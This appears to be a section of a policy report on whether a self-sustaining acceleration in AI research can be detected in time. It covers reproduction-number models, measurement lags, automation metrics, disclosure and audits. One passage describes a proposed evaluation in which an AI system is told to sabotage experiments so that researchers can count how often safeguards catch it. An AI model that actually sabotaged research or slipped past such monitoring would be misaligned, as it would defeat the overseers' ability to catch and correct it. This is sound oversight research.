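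## Whether a breakpoint can be detected before it is passed

Governments that prefer to watch AI research and decide later are relying on someone noticing a breakpoint in time. If the breakpoint is the start of self-sustaining acceleration, there may be little to notice. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows why, using a model built around a reproduction number. In an epidemic, this is the number of people each infected person infects, and the outbreak grows if it is above one. In Burtsev's model, a number above one means that an improvement in AI leads to further improvement larger than itself.

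### A reproduction number for AI research

Leaving out the symbols, the definition is:

reproduction number = (potential gain × share that gets through) ÷ rate at which research gets harder

The potential gain is the percentage by which research productivity would rise if AI became 1% better at research and all of the benefit reached the next model. Some of the benefit usually doesn't reach it, because a proposed change fails its tests or waits months for a reviewer. The denominator is the percentage by which research productivity falls for each 1% of progress because the easier improvements have already been made.

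Suppose that the potential gain is 0.8%, half of it gets through, and research gets harder by 0.5%. The reproduction number is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, so the effects of each improvement fade. If the company then finds a faster way to test and approve changes, and 70% of the gain gets through, the number rises to 1.12, above the threshold of 1, even though the company hasn't trained a new model.

The crossing therefore doesn't happen at any particular level of capability, and two companies using the same AI system could be on opposite sides of the line. The crossing also doesn't require full automation. Burtsev points out that a company can pass on most of the gain while people still do much of the work, and that a highly autonomous system can pass on little if its results keep failing evaluation.

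In the earlier growth equation, the reproduction number equals r × s, where s is the response of research effort to algorithmic efficiency, so the reproduction number and loop strength pass one at the same point. Under full automation on fixed chips, the reproduction number is r. Burtsev's main addition is the delay before an improvement speeds up research, which he sets at half a year in his main simulations.

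The delay helps show how gradually the growth rate changes as the reproduction number passes 1. Suppose a company gets slightly ahead of its expected progress, and that without feedback the growing difficulty of research would erase 63% of this head start within a year. With a half-year delay, the head start shrinks by about 3% a year at a reproduction number of 0.95 and grows by about 3% a year at 1.05. Even at 2, it grows by only about 70% a year, and extra research could not make it more than double every half year unless the company also shortened the delay.

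### Why fast progress is poor evidence

In Burtsev's basic model, buying more chips or hiring more researchers speeds up progress but also uses up the easy improvements sooner. These two effects cancel out in the reproduction number, so a company that spends heavily can progress very fast while its reproduction number is well below 1, and a company whose number has just passed 1 can look no different from other companies.

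Burtsev illustrates this with simulations in which AI would take 24 years to reach general intelligence, and 96 years to reach superintelligence, if it did not help with research. He places these levels at 50% and 80% of the distance from present capability to the limit of current methods. The simulations with feedback differ only in the potential gain. The reproduction numbers in the table follow from his formula.

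| Simulation | Reproduction number at the start | Highest reproduction number | Years to general intelligence | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Weak self-amplification | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Temporary takeoff | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Rapid transition | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Whether the number has ever passed one is a poor guide to how soon general intelligence or superintelligence will arrive. With weak self-amplification, the number barely exceeds one and has fallen back to about 0.75 by the time AI reaches general intelligence, yet general intelligence still arrives in about half the time it would take without feedback. With smooth scaling, the number stays well below one, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years earlier.

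Nobody has measured most of the settings, which Burtsev chose to show different kinds of behaviour. The years are useful for comparing the simulations with one another, but they aren't forecasts.

Observers who look at one company at a time can also miss a crossing. Suppose three similar companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work, and each gains 0.25 from each of the other two through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. The number for the group is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25, or 1.1, although none could sustain an acceleration alone. Only somebody with data from all the companies could detect this collective crossing. In one of Burtsev's simulations, an open network of this kind goes from general intelligence to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three secretive companies take 6.1 years, even though they put in more research effort and their leader starts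 with a reproduction number of exactly one.

### What an observer would have to measure

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and that λ, the exponent on research effort, is 1. After three doublings of software efficiency, the pace of progress is about 1.10 times its starting value if r is 1.05, and about 0.90 times if r is 0.95. Chan, Winter and colleagues use a recent estimate that software improvements double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, all three take 13.1 months when progress is accelerating and 14.0 months when it is slowing, a difference of about four weeks. If λ is 0.3, as Forethought assumes, the pace changes by only about 3% either way.

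Current measurements are much too rough to detect this. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of yearly algorithmic progress that range from threefold to tenfold, with lower estimates for some parts of pretraining. Threefold is about 1.6 doublings a year and tenfold is about 3.3, so the estimates of the pace differ by a factor of two, while the two cases above end up only about 23% apart.

Some of this disagreement may not matter, because the estimates cover different parts of the development process. A company that used the same method every year could detect a change in pace even if the method always gave too high a figure. It would still need results repeatable to within a few per cent, and it would have to subtract the effect of its growing numbers of chips and staff.

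Missing such a gradual crossing would do little harm in itself. The danger is that the reproduction number keeps rising while observers wait for enough data to be sure that anything has changed.

### A change in trend that took twenty months to establish

For example, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. The new rate was about 15 points a year, which implies an old rate of about 8. The analysis used data up to December 2025, so the wait between the change and its detection was at least twenty months.

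Such a delay is hard to avoid. Three months after the change, the old and new trends would have differed by less than two points, and after six months by about 3.5. One unusually good model could account for either gap. Analysts needed many more models to tell a lasting change from a single strong release, and they could estimate the date of the change only by fitting lines to scores from before and after it.

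Research automation is very unlikely to have started this acceleration. Nine months later, in January 2025, AI wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code, and Anthropic did not release Claude Code until the following month. Reasoning models are a more likely cause. Companies train them by trial and error to work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI introduced its first, o1, in September 2024. That was some months after the date Epoch AI's fitted lines suggest, but that date is approximate. AI may have helped sustain the faster pace later, but the index alone can't show whether it did.

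METR established the more recent change at Anthropic somewhat sooner, about thirteen months after October 2025, with the advantage of seeing unreleased models.

Whether a delay of thirteen or twenty months is too long depends on how quickly progress accelerates. Chan, Winter and colleagues work through a fast case, using averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which gives an r of about 1.4. With full automation and no shortage of chips or data, each doubling of software takes about 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months as it was at the start.

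On the same figures, the pace doubles after about nine and a half months and triples after about thirteen. Analysts who took as long as METR did would report the acceleration when progress was already three times as fast, and four months later it would be ten times as fast. A report after twenty months would come too late, because the pace in the equation becomes infinite before then. In reality, some limit would already have stopped the acceleration.

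This case depends heavily on λ being above one, which Tadepalli's model, for example, does not allow. If r stays the same but λ is 0.3, a tenfold increase in pace takes about six years instead of 17 months, and a thirteen-month delay would leave plenty of time to react. Better estimates of λ would help governments decide how quickly they need evidence.

### Estimating the condition before it holds

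Watching the pace of progress can confirm an acceleration only after it has begun. An alternative is to estimate the strength of the feedback while it is still too weak to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring the three parts of their condition, tracking their product over time, and extrapolating to when it might exceed 1. They call this "arguably the most important empirical exercise" for judging whether a self-sustaining acceleration will occur.

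Their present estimates put the product at about 0.56 if Anthropic's staff are right about a fourfold gain in productivity. At an illustrative growth rate of 40% a year, the product would pass one in about 21 months. If the true value today is 0.8, it would pass one in eight months, and if it is 0.4, in almost three years. So even an estimate accurate to within a factor of two leaves the date uncertain by about two years. The extrapolation also fails if the feedback rises in jumps, for instance because a new model takes over a task that had held everything else back.

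The hardest part to measure is how much a better model adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using a randomised trial. In their example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15%. Anthropic could test this by giving the newer model to a random half of its teams and comparing their productivity with that of the other teams.

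Distinguishing a 15% gain from a 9% gain would be difficult, because research projects vary so much in difficulty and luck. Comparing models five points apart would be easier, since gains of 9% and 15% a point compound to about 54% and 101%. But the weaker model would be older, so the comparison would measure the average gain over the recent past and might miss a sharp rise with the latest model, which is the most important thing for a warning system to detect.

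This method could give a year or more of notice if the feedback strengthens steadily. Only the company could run the trial, but an outside evaluator could design it and check the results.

### Signs of automation inside a company

Other measurements could show how close a company is to full automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, ranging from laboratory tests to a company's payroll. Several could change as a breakpoint approached.

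| Metric | Possible sign | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Research results of AI alone, people alone, and people with AI | Adding people no longer improves the result | It depends on which experts and which tasks the testers choose |
| Computing power needed for a fixed performance | It falls much faster, and keeps doing so | The sign appears only after progress has sped up |
| How researchers spend their time, recorded by software | They move from doing research to checking it | Researchers in a hurry may also check less |
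| Number and seniority of researchers | The company needs fewer people | It may keep people for other reasons, or cut jobs to save money |
| Use of computing power | More of it goes to running AI systems inside the company | The share can grow very fast from almost nothing |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | The share rises | It also rises when a company buys chips for a larger training run |
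| List of actions that AI may take without approval | The list comes to include major decisions | A company may be taking more risks with the same AI system |

The first metric is the closest to a direct test of full automation. As long as experts working with AI do better than AI alone, people are still contributing something. The gap would narrow before it closed, so testers could see full automation coming. But they would need tests of every important part of research, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that current evaluations mostly cover software engineering. An AI system could match experts working with AI on all of those evaluations while people still made better decisions about what to study.

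No single metric is reliable, so they recommend reading several together. For example, it would be worrying if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while a growing share of its work turned out to contain errors. That combination would show a widening "oversight gap", their term for the difference between the oversight the research needs and what it gets, but it would not locate a breakpoint. They also propose telling an AI system to sabotage experiments in a copy of the company's research environment and counting how often the normal safeguards catch it. A company that catches few of these attempts has more reason to worry about a breakpoint, even if it doesn't know where the breakpoint is.

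Metrics alone do not determine when to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Chan, Padarath and colleagues do not specify a level at which automation becomes excessive. Anthropic and OpenAI have published similar measurements, but neither has proposed values that would trigger limits.

### Data that companies could publish

Companies already hold much of the information that outside researchers lack. The biggest unknowns for Cunningham and colleagues are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, and how much the models contribute, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces. They also want to know how much computing power went into models trained since 2024, and how many employees are researchers or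 engineers.

The estimate of r depends on how research spending is divided. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, a company's staff and chips for experiments also triple, and it runs a hundred times as many AI researchers. If those AI researchers account for 5% of the research budget, total research inputs have grown about 3.6-fold and r is about 0.86. If their share is 20%, inputs have grown about sixfold and r is about 0.61. No company has published this share, so an outsider can't tell which calculation is right.

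The growth of algorithmic efficiency may be even more valuable to know, since it is the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli also suggests that capping efficiency progress could prevent a software intelligence explosion if the cap kept the returns to efficiency at or below one, which would require a cut of only about 6% from his central estimate. But existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, so a regulator could not tell whether a 6% cut had been necessary or sufficient.

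To detect full automation approaching, a list of tasks would be more useful than an overall percentage. Anthropic has divided its model research and development into 378 categories, weighted them by the staff time they take, and rated how far AI has automated each one, but as Tadepalli notes, it has published only the combined shares. The full list would show whether the remaining human work is spread over many categories or concentrated in a few that have hardly changed. Concentration in a few would suggest bottlenecks, and rapid progress in those categories would be an early sign that the bottlenecks were disappearing.

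Companies have reason to keep some of this information secret, since spending and staffing figures could help their rivals. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. Totals would hide which company was furthest ahead, but they would help detect a breakpoint that companies pass collectively, which no company can see in its own figures.

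### Experiments with labour and chips

Published records may never show what would happen if a company had far more researchers but the same number of chips, because the two have grown together. Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that the debate about a software intelligence explosion needs experiments for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues describe a direct experiment in which a company randomly assigns its teams different amounts of labour and computing power, then compares their progress. If teams with extra labour but the usual number of chips do much better, a shortage of chips is less likely to stop an acceleration.

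Such an experiment would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper, and would allow much larger differences, since a company can run a hundred copies of an AI system more easily than it can hire a hundred researchers. But the results would depend on the weaknesses of today's AI systems.

The easiest test to run is a survey of research managers, who each estimate how much faster a team would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice as much of both. If the answers are 1.1, 1.2 and 1.8 times as fast, the separate gains multiply to 1.32, far below 1.8, so each input is of little use without the other. If the answers are 1.4, 1.4 and 1.8, the separate gains multiply to 1.96, above 1.8, and extra labour could largely make up for missing chips.

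Managers may guess badly, as programmers did when they estimated how much AI helped them. But a company could run the survey in a week, and both the survey and the experiments are possible years before full automation. The results would not date a breakpoint, but a government could use them to judge whether full automation was likely to lead to runaway progress or to a long wait for chips, and to decide how much to prepare.

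### Who would be able to look

A serious objection to all these methods is that the evidence stays inside AI companies. A company uses its best systems for research before it sells them, if it sells them at all. Public benchmarks and outside tests of released products would then reflect an earlier stage of automation. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without outsiders being able to see it.

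Existing law does little to help detect a breakpoint. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, the mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI for research inside a company or don't specify which measurements to report. Companies that voluntarily publish figures choose what to include and can stop publishing at any time. A company would have the strongest reason to stop publishing if the figures seemed to be grounds for slowing down.

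Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend standard reports to governments and outside auditors to help detect the start of an intelligence explosion. The reports would include the share of research contributions that AI makes and the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Governments could also require independent tests before a company uses a new system in its own research, or place auditors inside the companies, much as US government inspectors already work on site at nuclear power plants. The strictest requirements would apply to companies with the most capable research systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues leave the exact definition of an intelligence explosion to future work.

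In its assessment of Anthropic, METR found an acceleration that outsiders could not have measured as well, but the work took eleven weeks. If research were ten times as fast as today, eleven weeks would contain about two years of progress at the present pace. Auditors would need permanent access to the company's data so that they could update their estimates without starting a new investigation.

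Access does not guarantee a clear answer, since METR changed its mind more than once during its work. A government that received the report without Anthropic's redactions could judge it better than the public. But it might also misuse its position. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow down every company except one it favoured.

### How much notice each candidate would give

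Superhuman coding would probably be the easiest breakpoint to detect in advance. Engineers would notice that they were correcting the AI system less often, and evaluators with access to the model could compare it with expert programmers. On Kokotajlo's central assumptions, AI would speed up coding tenfold about five months before it reached the twentyfold speed-up he expects of an automated coder. People outside the company developing the system might get no warning if the company kept it for internal use. Estimates of the current speed-up also differ by more than a factor of two, so observers could easily misjudge when those five months began.

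Full automation might come with more warning, at least for a company that kept a detailed list of its research tasks. On Tadepalli's central estimate of how quickly longer time horizons let AI take over research tasks, the human share would fall from 10% to 1% in about eleven months. On his less favourable estimate, it would take about 28 months. On either estimate, the fall from 1% to 0.1% would take as long again. The company would see the remaining work shrink, but it could not be sure which task would be last or how long that task would take.

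The start of self-sustaining acceleration is the hardest breakpoint to observe, although in principle an estimate could provide at least a year's warning. For such an estimate, a company would have to measure how much each new model contributed to research and what it spent on each input. A regulator would need the same figures from every leading company to detect whether they had collectively passed the breakpoint. Without these figures, observers would have to wait for a change in the pace of progress, which took more than a year to establish in the two recent cases.

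### A warning line below the break

If the break is hard to detect, a safety rule can set a threshold that comes before it. Engineers similarly set a bridge's weight limit well below the load that would make it collapse. The limit is often a round number, but it is not arbitrary, because the engineers can explain how much margin it leaves and why.

The margin would have to cover the time observers need to measure progress and the time companies or governments need to respond. Suppose a rule takes effect when the product of the three parts of Cunningham and colleagues' condition reaches 0.7, and the breakpoint comes when it reaches one. If the product grows by 40% a year, the rule takes effect about thirteen months before the breakpoint, and an assessment as long as METR's would leave about ten months to act. If the product doubles every year, the rule takes effect only six months before the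 breakpoint, and the same assessment would leave about three and a half months.

The margin also has to cover measurement error. If the estimate might be 30% too low, the true value could already be one when the measured value is 0.7. To still have thirteen months of notice in that case, a government would have to set the line at about 0.5.

By that standard, Anthropic may already have crossed the line if its staff are right about the fourfold gain. If the true gain is twofold, the product is only about 0.28. Judging whether such a rule would already apply therefore depends on a staff survey, and a randomised trial inside the company could give a better estimate of the gain.
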